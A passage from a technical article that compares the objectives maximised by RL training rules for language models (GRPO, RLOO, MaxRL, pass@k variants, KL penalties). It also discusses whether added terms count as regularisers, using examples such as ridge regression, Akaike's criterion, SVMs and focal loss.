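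The derivation assumes that the model being updated is the one that produced the answers. Many implementations save computation by making several updates on each batch, and from the second update onwards the answers come from an older version of the model. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes out GRPO's objective for this case. If p is the older model's success probability, correct answers have weight √((1 − p)/p) and wrong answers have weight √(p/(1 − p)), and both weights stay fixed until the model generates a new batch. Without clipping or a KL penalty, the objective on that prompt comes to

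ρ/√(p(1 − p)) + a constant.

This is a straight line in ρ with the same slope as 2 arcsin √ρ at p. Within a batch, training therefore follows a tangent to the curve, and the slope is updated only when the model generates fresh answers. If ρ rose from 0.1 to 0.3 on one batch, the gradient weight would stay at 3.3, although the curve's slope at 0.3 is 2.2. The difference is minor when the steps are small.

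GRPO's published formula has the right gradient when one holds the older model fixed, but its value isn't the quantity that training increases. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that if one replaces the older model with the current one throughout, the formula reduces to the average advantage, which is zero for every model.

Clipping breaks the result in another way. Once an answer's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value under the older model, in the direction that its advantage favours, the answer stops contributing to the update. The update then depends on how far each answer's probability has moved, which no function of ρ alone can express. With one update per batch, no probability has moved yet, so clipping has no effect. GRPO's original division by answer length causes a similar problem, because it gives correct answers of different lengths different weights.

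A KL penalty is easier to deal with, since one can subtract it from F. Mroueh analyses a sequence of rounds in which the model reaches the penalised optimum on each batch before generating the next. Leaving out a small constant that GRPO adds to avoid dividing by zero, the odds of success after a round are

reference odds × exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))),

where p is the success probability after the previous round. For a reference success probability of 0.1 and β = 1, the success probability goes from 0.10 to 0.76, falls to 0.53, and settles at about 0.45. Setting the derivative of 2 arcsin √ρ minus the penalty to zero gives the same equation for the resting point. So the arcsine still describes where training ends up, even though each round maximises a straight line. Under the same penalty, training for plain accuracy would stop at 0.23.

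### What a finite number of samples maximises

Davis and Recht show how to remove the remaining assumption, that the number of samples is unlimited. They let the advantage of an answer be b_s if it is correct and a_s if it is wrong, where s is the number of correct answers among the other N − 1. RLOO and GRPO both have this form.

Hold the other N − 1 answers fixed. The average of advantage times ∇ log π for the remaining answer is b_s · ∇ρ + a_s · ∇(1 − ρ), which is (b_s − a_s) · ∇ρ. Averaging over s, and then integrating with respect to ρ, gives the objective

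F_N(ρ) = (1/N) · Σ (b_s − a_s) · I_ρ(s + 1, N − s), summed over s from 0 to N − 1.

Here I_ρ is the regularised incomplete beta function. It looks forbidding, but I_ρ(s + 1, N − s) is just the probability that at least s + 1 of N answers are correct. If exactly S answers are correct, the terms from s = 0 to s = S − 1 count and the rest do not. One can therefore rewrite the whole formula as an expected payoff:

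F_N(ρ) = expected value of c_S, where c_S = (1/N) · Σ (b_s − a_s), summed over s from 0 to S − 1.

The model makes N attempts at the prompt and receives a payoff c_S that depends on how many succeed. The update rule maximises the average payoff, and the advantages determine the payoffs.

For GRPO with N = 4, a correct answer has advantage 1.73, 1.00, 0.58 or 0 when the group contains one, two, three or four correct answers. A wrong answer has advantage 0, −0.58, −1.00 or −1.73 when the group contains none, one, two or three. The gaps b_s − a_s are therefore 1.73, 1.58, 1.58 and 1.73. The second row below is the running total of these gaps, scaled so that the final value is 1. The other rows are calculated the same way.

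| Rule with N = 4 | No correct answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO (accuracy) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Averaging over correct answers only | 0 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Unbiased rule for pass@2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Unbiased rule for pass@4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row is for a simple form of rejection sampling that discards the wrong answers and fine-tunes on the average of the correct ones. Before scaling, its payoff for S correct answers is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/S. The pass@2 payoffs are the estimates that Chen and colleagues' formula gives for each number of correct answers.

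GRPO's row is surprisingly close to RLOO's. With four answers per prompt, GRPO maximises almost exactly accuracy, and its objective approaches the arcsine only slowly as N grows. GRPO's gradient weight on a very hard prompt can't exceed √(N − 1), the advantage of a lone correct answer, whereas the arcsine's weight grows without limit as ρ falls. With 16 answers, the number DeepSeek used for R1, a prompt with ρ = 0.01 has a weight of 3.7, compared with 10.1 in the population limit. This makes its weight about twice that of a prompt with ρ = 0.5, rather than five times. This probably weakens arguments that rest on GRPO's strong preference for hard prompts.

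The payoffs also limit which objectives a rule can maximise, because an expected payoff over N attempts is a polynomial in ρ of degree at most N. Davis and Recht show that one can choose the advantages to match any such polynomial exactly, so an unbiased rule for pass@k exists whenever k is at most N. For other smooth functions F, they set b_s − a_s equal to F'(s/(N − 1)), and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. No fixed N gives log ρ exactly. One can get it by sampling until a set number of correct answers has appeared and averaging over those, but a prompt with ρ = 0.005 needs 200 attempts per correct answer on average.

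In the dispute over regularisers and surrogates, directness alone can't show that one description of an objective is better than another. A rule that trains for pass@4 directly maximises its expected payoff, with nothing added, but so do GRPO, RLOO and every other rule of this form. A more informative test is whether anybody wants the payoff. A programmer who will run four candidates against unit tests wants payoffs of 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 for zero to four successes. A user who will see one of the four answers picked at random wants 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1. It is hard to think of anyone who wants 0.26 for one success and 0.74 for three.

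### The disagreement over the right function

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training should maximise log ρ, where ρ is the probability that a language model gives to the right answer, summed over all the chains of reasoning that lead to it. They start from supervised classification, where the standard practice is to maximise the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. In their view, people maximise ρ instead of log ρ because the sampling step prevents ordinary differentiation, and not because ρ is the better objective.

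They expand the logarithm as

log ρ = −(1 − ρ) − (1 − ρ)²/2 − (1 − ρ)³/3 − …

Since (1 − ρ)^k is 1 − pass@k, this means that

∇ log ρ = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Keeping only the first term gives ordinary training on the expected reward, which they therefore call a first-order approximation of maximum likelihood. Keeping T terms gives the gradient a weight of (1 − (1 − ρ)^T)/ρ, which is 1 when T = 1 and approaches 1/ρ as T grows.

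They then prove that averaging over the correct answers among N samples, and skipping the prompt if there are none, maximises the first N terms exactly. The payoff 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/S gives the same result. Under RLOO, drawing more answers makes the update less noisy without changing the objective, whereas here it also moves the objective closer to log ρ.

MaxRL, the method used in practice, differs slightly. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides the result by that average, and skips prompts with no correct answers. The subtraction would leave the expected update unchanged if it were applied to every group, but skipping it for groups with no correct answers removes one term of the series, so N answers give N − 1 terms. With N = 4, the scaled payoffs are 0, 0.41, 0.68, 0.86 and 1. With N = 16, a prompt with ρ = 0.01 has about seven times the weight of one with ρ =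 0.5, so MaxRL favours low-ρ prompts much more strongly than GRPO does.

Calling expected reward a "first-order approximation" of log ρ overstates the connection between them, because the same is true of every function in the family ρ^q/q. Near ρ = 1, where the expansion is taken, any smooth function with a positive slope is approximately a multiple of accuracy plus a constant. The approximation is also very poor for hard prompts, which are the ones the argument is about. At ρ = 0.9, the first-order term, ρ − 1, is −0.10 and log ρ is −0.105, but at ρ = 0.01 they are −0.99 and −4.61.

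The expansion in pass@k is more distinctive, because every coefficient is positive. One can write GRPO's objective for N = 4 in the same way, and it comes to

1.73 · pass@1 − 0.23 · pass@2 + 0.15 · pass@3.

Someone might want to maximise a positive mixture if, for example, they don't know how many attempts the model will get and expect small numbers to be more common than large ones. A negative coefficient on pass@2 doesn't correspond to any such goal.

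Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any F to ρ itself, and they also doubt the likelihood interpretation. They note that maximising log ρ is maximum likelihood in the usual sense only if the prompt has a single correct answer. They compare prompts with several correct answers to classification problems in which an example can have many acceptable labels, and they know of no rigorous justification for the logarithm there. Tajwar and colleagues have a reasonable reply for mathematics. They count only the final answer, which is usually unique, and treat the reasoning as an unobserved intermediate step. The reply is weaker for code, where many programs pass the same tests. One can still speak of the likelihood of passing, but passing is then an outcome the engineer wants rather than data that someone collected.

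The case for the logarithm in classification is also hard to borrow because it rests partly on log loss rewarding calibrated probabilities. If 70% of the images of some kind are cats, the best prediction under log loss is 70%. This matters when the labels are uncertain. With a checker and an answerable question, the desired success probability is always 1, and every increasing F has its maximum there. Any advantage of the logarithm must therefore come from how it distributes effort before training reaches that point.

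Tajwar and colleagues' more concrete criticism of GRPO concerns its gradient weights. The weight 1/ρ falls steadily as a prompt gets easier, whereas GRPO's weight rises again above ρ = ½, so GRPO gives extra weight to prompts that the model has nearly mastered. They conjecture that this contributes to the loss of pass@k seen after GRPO training when the training set contains many easy prompts, and they report that MaxRL outperforms both GRPO and RLOO in their experiments.

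Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, also object to the division by the standard deviation but draw the opposite conclusion. They regard it as a bias and remove it, which leaves the advantage r − ρ̂, and so F(ρ) = ρ. They remove the division by answer length too.

Whether "bias" is the right word depends on the target. GRPO's average update is a biased estimate of ∇ρ. By Davis and Recht's formula, it is also an exactly unbiased estimate of ∇F_N, where F_N is GRPO's own expected payoff. Someone who thinks the target is log ρ could call RLOO biased on the same grounds. So the charge presupposes that accuracy is the goal, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. (The division by answer length is different, because few people would defend a preference between two correct answers that comes from their length alone.)

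The best defence offered for the standard deviation concerns noise. If S of N answers are correct, the observed rate S/N has variance ρ(1 − ρ)/N, which is about 25 times as large at ρ = 0.5 as at ρ = 0.01. When N is large enough, the variance of arcsin √(S/N) is about 1/(4N) whatever ρ is, and statisticians have used the transformation for this purpose since the 1940s. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out the connection but leave open whether it makes training more stable. They also cite work by Khatri and colleagues in which RLOO was competitive with GRPO. Davis and Recht say they are not sure why the arcsine would be a good choice.

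### Rewards with more than two values

All of this relies on rewards being 0 or 1. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward on a prompt, GRPO's update in the population limit is ∇μ/σ. When rewards are 0 or 1, σ is a function of μ, so we can integrate the update to find an objective. When rewards take more values, two models can have the same μ but different σ, and in general GRPO has no objective of this kind because no function has ∇μ/σ as its gradient.

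Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory by turning a graded reward into many pass-or-fail tests. For rewards between 0 and 1, each threshold τ defines a test that an answer passes if its reward exceeds τ. The expected reward equals the probability of passing, averaged over all thresholds. They apply an increasing function to each of these probabilities before averaging:

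J = average over τ of φ(probability that the reward exceeds τ).

Taking φ(p) = p gives the expected reward. Taking φ(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k gives best-of-k, the expected highest reward among k answers. The paper's own method, TailRL, takes φ(p) = log p, and its gradient is the sum of the best-of-k gradients with weights 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. When the reward is 0 or 1, all the thresholds define the same test, φ becomes F, and TailRL becomes MaxRL.

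Suppose one model gets a reward of 0.5 on 99% of its answers and 1 on the rest, while a second gets 1 on 40% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The first has the higher expected reward, 0.505 against 0.40. But TailRL's objective is higher for the second, −0.92 against −2.30, because the first model passes the harder half of the thresholds only 1% of the time.

TailRL estimates the gradient from a finite group by splitting the credit for each threshold equally among the answers whose rewards exceed it. With rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the four answers receive 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.65. The best answer gets most of the credit because it alone passes the thresholds between 0.5 and 1. As in MaxRL, the number of answers in the group determines how many terms of the series the rule maximises, and subtracting the group's average credit reduces that number by one.

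Ramasubramanian and colleagues present the method as having no weighting to tune, since all thresholds count equally. But they also prove that weighting the thresholds unequally is equivalent to first applying an increasing function to the rewards, so the choice of reward scale still sets the weighting. Squaring every reward in the example above lowers the first model's score from −2.30 to −3.45 and leaves the second's at −0.92. With 0/1 rewards the scale makes no difference to this comparison, but with graded rewards somebody has to decide whether going from 0.5 to 1 is worth as much as going from 0 to 0.5.

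## What makes an added term a regulariser

One can write any objective F(ρ) as ρ plus an extra term, F(ρ) − ρ, so being able to write it this way doesn't show that the extra term is a regulariser. Whether it is one depends on the definition of "regulariser", which varies across textbooks and surveys.

### Four kinds of definition

The narrowest definition concerns form. According to Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, the older literature on neural networks reserved the word for a penalty term in the loss function, so that training minimises

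error on the training data + λ · penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The classic example is *weight decay*, which penalises half the sum of the squared weights. The usual rationale is that small weights make for a simpler function, which has less room to fit accidents of the training data.

The same penalty can also express a prior belief. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we believe each weight follows a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/λ. The negative logarithm of that belief is the weight-decay penalty plus a constant. If the error term is a negative log-likelihood, minimising the sum of the error and the penalty therefore finds the most probable weights given the belief and the data. A third way to describe the penalty is as a constraint, because in simple models, minimising the error while keeping the sum of squared weights under a suitable limit gives the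 same answer.

Broader definitions identify regularisation by its purpose. Kukačka and colleagues quote a textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, which counts any change to a learning algorithm "intended to reduce its test error but not its training error". They find this slightly too strict, because weight decay also lowered the training error of AlexNet, an image classifier. Their own definition covers any supplementary technique intended to improve results on unseen data. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) distinguishes "explicit" methods, meant to reduce a model's complexity, from "implicit" ones, meant only to lower error on unseen data, but acknowledges that the border is vague. *Regularização, aprendizagem profunda e interdisciplinaridade em problemas inversos mal-postos* (2025), a Portuguese text, collects rival definitions, including one that counts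 anything that makes up for a shortage of data as regularisation.

Defining a regulariser by its purpose is awkward, because the same formula can be a regulariser when one engineer adds it and something else when another adds it with a different intention.

These definitions suggest five questions to ask about a term:

1. Does it depend on something other than the fit to the training data? For Kukačka and colleagues, a regularisation term may depend on anything except the correct outputs, so one can compute it for an unlabelled example.
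2. Does it pull the optimum away from a perfect fit, as a penalty or a constraint normally does?
3. Does it improve the same metric on unseen data?
4. Would one drop it if data were unlimited?
5. Did somebody add it from outside, or does it follow from the target metric?

If the answer to the first question is no, the term may still count as a regulariser under the broader definitions. Kukačka and colleagues classify regularisation methods by whether they act on the data, the architecture, the error function, the added term or the optimisation procedure. A function of ρ depends on the marks, so in this scheme it is part of the error function, which can still have a regularising effect.

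### Ridge regression

*Ridge regression* minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. For a line through the origin, y = wx, the best slope is

w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ).

Suppose the true slope is 2 and there are two noisy observations, y = 3 at x = 1 and y = 5 at x = 2. Without a penalty, the fitted slope is 13/5 = 2.6. With λ = 1, it is 13/6, or about 2.17, which is closer to the true slope, although the squared error on the two observations rises from 0.20 to 1.14.

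The penalty depends only on w, so we can compute it without knowing any value of y, and it moves the optimum away from the best fit. Whether it helps on unseen data depends on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the penalty lowers the expected squared error of the slope from 0.80 to 0.67. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same penalty raises it from 0.05 to 0.15. This may be why the broader definitions are based on a term's intended effect rather than its results.

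The penalty has less effect as the amount of data grows, so nobody has to remove it. It shrinks the slope by one sixth with two observations, but by only one part in 5,001 with 2,000 observations at the same two points.

The penalty's origin is less definite because it depends on the target. The penalty is added from outside if the target is low squared error, but it can be derived from the target if that is the most probable slope given a bell-shaped prior.

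### What a KL penalty can choose and a function of ρ cannot

The KL penalty is the least controversial regulariser in the training of language models. If a(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y, and π(y) the trained model's, the objective is

ρ − β · KL, with KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/a(y)).

The penalty depends on the probability of every individual answer, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows why this matters. With a 0/1 reward, every model that always answers correctly earns the maximum, whether it gives the same correct answer each time or spreads its probability over all the correct answers. Maximising the expected reward therefore has no unique solution.

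One of Dymetman's examples has five possible answers, and the first three are correct. The reference model gives the five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25.

| Model | Probabilities of the three correct answers | ρ | KL | ρ − 0.1 · KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always gives the first answer | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.30 | 0.77 |
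| Reference model with wrong answers removed | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The models in the last two rows have the same ρ, so every function F(ρ), including pass@k for every k, gives both of them the score F(1). Even a model that always repeats one correct answer has a pass@1000 of 1. With the KL penalty, the model in the last row scores higher than the one above it for every positive β. Below the maximum, too, no function of ρ can separate two models that have the same success probability on every prompt, however one averages it.

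Splitting the KL into parts shows where the difference comes from. If Q is the reference model's success probability, the KL is the sum of

- ρ · log(ρ/Q) + (1 − ρ) · log((1 − ρ)/(1 − Q)), for changing the success probability;
- ρ times the divergence among the correct answers;
- (1 − ρ) times the divergence among the wrong answers.

For a given reference model, the top line is a function of ρ. It is 0.69 for both models that always succeed. The model that always gives the first answer incurs a further 1.61 because it never gives the other two correct answers, and that part cannot be written as a function of ρ.

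As β approaches zero, the best possible model approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the *filtered model*. The filtered model keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the correct answers. This holds if training can reach any distribution, but real models can't represent every distribution, so a small β can have the opposite effect.

Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The trained model generates the third symbol from the second alone, so it can't match the first symbol reliably unless it also restricts the second. At β = 0.5, the best model found gives 37% of its probability to the sequence 000. At β = 0.2 the figure is 63%, and at β = 0.1 it is 97%. Almost all of its answers are then correct, but it rarely produces any of the other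 eight correct sequences. A KL penalty can therefore select among equally successful models, but it does not guarantee that the selected model keeps a variety of answers.

The label is uncontroversial, yet the five questions do not all get a plain "yes".

| Question | Ridge penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on something besides the fit? | Yes, the slope | Yes, the probability of each answer |
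| Moves the optimum away from a perfect fit? | Yes | Yes, ρ stays below 1 |
| Improves the same metric on unseen data? | If the noise is large enough | Not its main purpose |
| Unnecessary with unlimited data? | Yes | Not if it protects other abilities |
| Added from outside? | Usually | Usually |

Dymetman notes that without the KL penalty, the objective does not refer to the original model, which allows "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of abilities that training does not reward. More mathematics problems would not remove that danger, because success on them does not measure the other abilities. So if the KL penalty counts as a regulariser, regularisation requires neither a benefit on the same metric nor a shortage of data.

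Up to a constant, the KL-penalised objective also equals −β times the divergence of the trained model from the penalised optimum, which is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β). Dymetman prefers to see training this way, as imitating a target distribution rather than maximising a reward with a penalty attached. But the target distribution is built from the reward, the reference model and β, and it is hard to see why anyone would have wanted it before deciding on the penalty, whereas people wanted pass@k before anyone split it into ρ and a remainder.

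### Akaike's criterion: a penalty derived from the target

A curve with more adjustable parameters always fits the data at least as well as a simpler special case of it. The criterion that Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973 scores a model by

log L − d,

where L is the highest likelihood that the model gives to the data and d is the number of parameters. (The usual published form multiplies this by −2, so that lower is better.) If a straight line with two parameters reaches a log-likelihood of −50.0 and a cubic with four reaches −48.5, their scores are −52.0 and −52.5, and the criterion favours the line.

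Akaike derived the term −d as a correction for overstated fit, although it looks like a penalty on complexity. Suppose we estimate the mean of a normal distribution whose variance we know. In expected log-likelihood, the sample mean fits the sample better than the true mean does by ½, and fits a fresh sample of the same size worse by ½. The original fit therefore overstates the fit to new data by 1 on average, which is the number of parameters. Akaike showed that, for large samples and under suitable conditions, the overstatement with d parameters is about d.

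Forster and Sober brought this result into the philosophy of science in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). They argue that data can support a choice about what form a curve should take, because one can estimate from the data how accurately each family of curves will predict. On the traditional view, the data can't settle that choice, so it has to rest on prior probabilities, a preference for simplicity or some background theory. On their account, simplicity matters as a means to accurate prediction, and no separate preference for it is needed.

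The derivation decided this reading, and it also fixed the size of the penalty. Someone who simply liked simple models could subtract 3 for each parameter, but the result would no longer estimate predictive accuracy. (The coefficient on ρ(1 − ρ) in pass@2 is likewise fixed at 1.)

The term still acts as a regulariser even though it is derived from the target. It depends on the number of parameters, moves the choice away from the closest fit, and is meant to improve prediction of new data. Its influence also fades as the sample grows, because differences in log-likelihood between a good model and a bad one grow with the number of observations while d stays the same. Whether a term is added or derived therefore doesn't determine whether it is a regulariser, though it can show whether the term's strength can be adjusted.

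### Support vector machines: a penalty that equals a worst case

A regularised support vector machine classifies x by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ + b and minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the length of w:

c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + b)).

The standard explanation is that the penalty restricts the complexity of the classifier. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that the same expression has no penalty in it if one describes it differently. Imagine an adversary who can move the training points, by a total distance of at most c, to make the loss as large as possible. If no linear classifier separates the two classes, the loss after the adversary's best move is exactly the expression above:

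max over moves δ of Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ − δᵢ⟩ + b)), with Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c.

(For norms other than ordinary length, one measures the moves in the corresponding dual norm.)

The proof has two steps. First, moving a point by one unit can raise its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖, so the adversary can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖. Second, the classifier gets at least one point wrong because the classes overlap, and the adversary can reach this bound by moving that point the whole distance c.

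For example, let w = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.5, with positive examples at 1 and −1.5 and a negative example at −1. The classifier misclassifies only the example at −1.5, and the total loss is 4. Moving that example to −2 raises the loss to 5, an increase equal to c‖w‖. Moving the example at 1 by the same distance instead would not raise the loss, because its margin would still be large enough for zero loss.

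The equality holds for every w and b, so no experiment on the trained classifier could show which description is right. Xu and colleagues offer their description as an alternative explanation of why regularised classifiers do well on new data. They treat the test set as a slightly moved copy of the training set, and use this idea to give a new proof that the method approaches the best possible result as data accumulate.

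On the complexity view, c is a number to tune by trial and error, but on the robustness view it is an amount of disturbance, so someone who knows roughly how noisy the measurements are can set it directly. The robustness view also helps in choosing the norm for the penalty. Ordinary length treats disturbances in every direction alike, so a different norm fits better if some features are noisier than others. To find out whether they are, Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other.

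The descriptions also differ on whether the penalty still matters with unlimited data. If the only concern is overfitting, a fixed c is enough, and the penalty shrinks relative to the total loss as examples accumulate. But if each of m examples can really move by 0.1, as when spammers alter their messages, then c is 0.1m and the penalty never becomes negligible. Which case applies depends on where the data come from and can't be determined from the formula.

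### Focal loss: an entropy bonus or a surrogate

*Focal loss* changes the cross-entropy used to train classifiers. If p is the probability that the model gives to the true label,

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p.

At γ = 0, the focal loss is cross-entropy. At γ = 2, its factor (1 − p)^γ reduces the loss to 1% of cross-entropy for an example with p = 0.9, but only to 81% for an example with p = 0.1. Lin and colleagues proposed the focal loss in 2017 for detecting objects in images, and it became popular for data in which some classes are much rarer than others.

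Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, give it a second reading. They prove that, for γ of at least 1,

focal loss ≥ cross-entropy − γ · (entropy of the predicted distribution).

Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over several labels. "Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss" concludes that replacing cross-entropy with focal loss in effect adds a bonus for entropy, which discourages overconfidence. Its experiments support the claim about overconfidence. For one network on the image dataset CIFAR-100, setting γ to 3 reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17.5% to 5.1%, and the error rate fell slightly, from 23.3% to 22.8%.

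The inequality supports this reading less than it may appear to. When each training label is certain, only the true label's share of the entropy, −p log p, enters the bound. The two sides are then equal at γ = 1, but at γ = 2 they have different minima. The right-hand side is lowest at p ≈ 0.73, as one would expect with a bonus for uncertainty, while focal loss keeps falling until p = 1. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that minimising focal loss on such labels makes the prediction match the label. Like the bonus in pass@2, this bonus therefore leaves the optimum at a perfect fit.

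Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, treat the whole expression as a surrogate. They prove that it is classification-calibrated for every γ, so minimising it over all functions gives the classifier with the fewest errors. But for γ above zero it isn't *strictly proper*, meaning the probabilities that minimise it are generally not the true ones. For example, if 70% of the images with certain features are cats and the rest are dogs, focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest when the predicted probability of a cat is about 58%.

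They also show how to undo the distortion. One divides each predicted probability v by

(1 − v)^γ − γ · v · (1 − v)^(γ−1) · log v

and rescales the results to sum to one, which turns 58% back into 70%. Mukhoti and colleagues had derived the same function for another purpose. It is the factor by which focal loss multiplies the gradient of cross-entropy. They described its fall at high p as a regularising effect on the network's weights.

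With many classes, the minimiser of focal loss can be overconfident. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the entropy account can't explain this, since it implies only underconfidence. But their experiments favour reading focal loss as a regulariser. On CIFAR-10, the γ that gave the most reliable confidence was 0 for a small network, 1 for a larger one and 2 for the largest, and it rose to 3 when they trained the largest network on only a tenth of the data. The best strength of a regulariser should rise like this with larger networks and less data, which a theory about the exact minimum with unlimited data doesn't predict.

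Their explanation is that large networks trained on limited data become overconfident, focal loss tends to make them underconfident, and at some γ the two errors cancel. This would also explain why focal loss did worse than cross-entropy on most of 30 further datasets. Focal loss can therefore regularise in practice even though the entropy formula does not fully describe it.

Disagreement over how to describe the loss continued after the theorems. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022) repeats the entropy account, while *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss* (2024) derives a different regulariser from the same loss, one that reduces the loss's curvature. Which account matters depends partly on what the user needs from the classifier. Someone who wants only the more probable label can ignore the distortion, since 58% and 70% both lead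 to "cat", but a doctor who sends uncertain cases to a specialist needs accurate probabilities.

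## One objective with two descriptions: GRPO for pass@2

Two training rules lead to the disputed objective. One gives easy prompts less weight in GRPO, and the other adapts GRPO to train for success within two attempts instead of one. With many answers per prompt, they produce the same updates.

### Two rules with the same gradient weight

*Skew-R* gives easy prompts less weight by multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1 − ρ̂, where ρ̂ is the observed success rate on the prompt. Thrampoulidis and colleagues arrived at it by simplifying an earlier rule from *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). That rule adds advantages designed for pass@k, weighted by ρ̂, to GRPO's ordinary advantages, weighted by 1 − ρ̂. With 16 answers per prompt and k of 6 or more, the pass@k advantages are close to zero on easy prompts and have a small weight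 on hard ones, so the sum is approximately GRPO's advantages times 1 − ρ̂.

Since GRPO's gradient weight is 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), the gradient weight of skew-R is

(1 − ρ)/√(ρ(1 − ρ)) = √((1 − ρ)/ρ).

This is 3 at ρ = 0.1, 1 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.33 at ρ = 0.9. To integrate it, write the numerator 1 − ρ as ½ + ½(1 − 2ρ):

√((1 − ρ)/ρ) = 1/(2√(ρ(1 − ρ))) + (1 − 2ρ)/(2√(ρ(1 − ρ))).

The first fraction is the derivative of arcsin √ρ and the second is the derivative of √(ρ(1 − ρ)), so skew-R maximises

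F(ρ) = arcsin √ρ + √(ρ(1 − ρ)).

F rises from 0 at ρ = 0 to π/2, or about 1.57, at ρ = 1.

GRPO for pass@2 is derived from the metric. The derivative of pass@2 with respect to ρ is 2(1 − ρ), because making one attempt succeed helps only if the other fails. The rule therefore multiplies each answer's GRPO advantage by the share of wrong answers among the other N − 1. As N grows, this share approaches 1 − ρ for both correct and wrong answers, and the gradient weight approaches skew-R's, but with eight answers the two methods' advantages still differ.

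| Correct answers out of 8 | Skew-R: each correct / each wrong answer | GRPO for pass@2: each correct / each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 / −0.33 | 2.65 / −0.32 |
| 2 | 1.30 / −0.43 | 1.48 / −0.41 |
| 4 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 0.57 / −0.43 |
| 7 | 0.05 / −0.33 | 0.05 / 0 |

When seven of the eight answers are correct, skew-R still lowers the probability of the wrong one, but GRPO for pass@2 does not, because any pair that includes the wrong answer also includes a correct one.

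The two rules also maximise different expected payoffs when N is small. With four answers per prompt, the payoffs for one, two, three and four successes are as follows, scaled so that the last is 1.

| Rule with N = 4 | 1 correct | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased rule for pass@2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO for pass@2 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| Skew-R | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1 |
| MaxRL | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 1 |

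At this group size, GRPO for pass@2 maximises pass@2 almost exactly, while skew-R is nearly the same as MaxRL, which approximates log ρ. GRPO for pass@2 and skew-R therefore share an objective only in the population limit.

In that limit, one can also write the objective as a function of pass@2 alone by substituting ρ = 1 − √(1 − pass@2). Its slope with respect to pass@2 is 1/(2√(ρ(1 − ρ))), which is always positive. Up to a factor of 2, GRPO for pass@2 therefore divides the gradient of pass@2 by the standard deviation of the 0/1 reward, as GRPO does with the gradient of accuracy.

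Some GRPO-style rules for pass@2 have a different objective. The pass@k part of the earlier blend, used alone with k = 2, in effect divides by the standard deviation of the pass@2 reward, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that it maximises arcsin √(pass@2). Its gradient weight is 1/√(ρ(2 − ρ)), which is still about 1 when the model almost always solves a prompt, while skew-R's weight falls to zero.

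Changing how problems are sampled can produce the effect of skew-R without changing the advantages. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, sampled each problem in proportion to one minus its success rate when training its 2025 language model, Kimi k1.5. Combined with GRPO, this sampling gives the gradient weight of skew-R. Kimi's own update subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so with this sampling its gradient weight is 1 − ρ. Leaving aside its penalties, the objective is then ρ − ρ²/2, which is half of pass@2. Moonshot AI adopted the sampling to concentrate effort where the model was weakest, and did not present it as training for two attempts.

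### The two arguments, premise by premise

The argument for calling the extra term a regulariser has five premises.

1. The target is the 0/1 reward.
2. GRPO already pursues this target, because arcsin √ρ rises with ρ.
3. The objective of skew-R is arcsin √ρ plus √(ρ(1 − ρ)).
4. By itself, the extra term is largest at ρ = ½, so above that point it pulls against further success on the training prompts.
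5. A term that pulls against success on the training prompts is a regulariser.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues offer the link to overfitting as an intuition. They say that someone still has to define overfitting precisely for this kind of training and connect the definition to the extra term.

The argument for calling the whole objective a surrogate has four premises.

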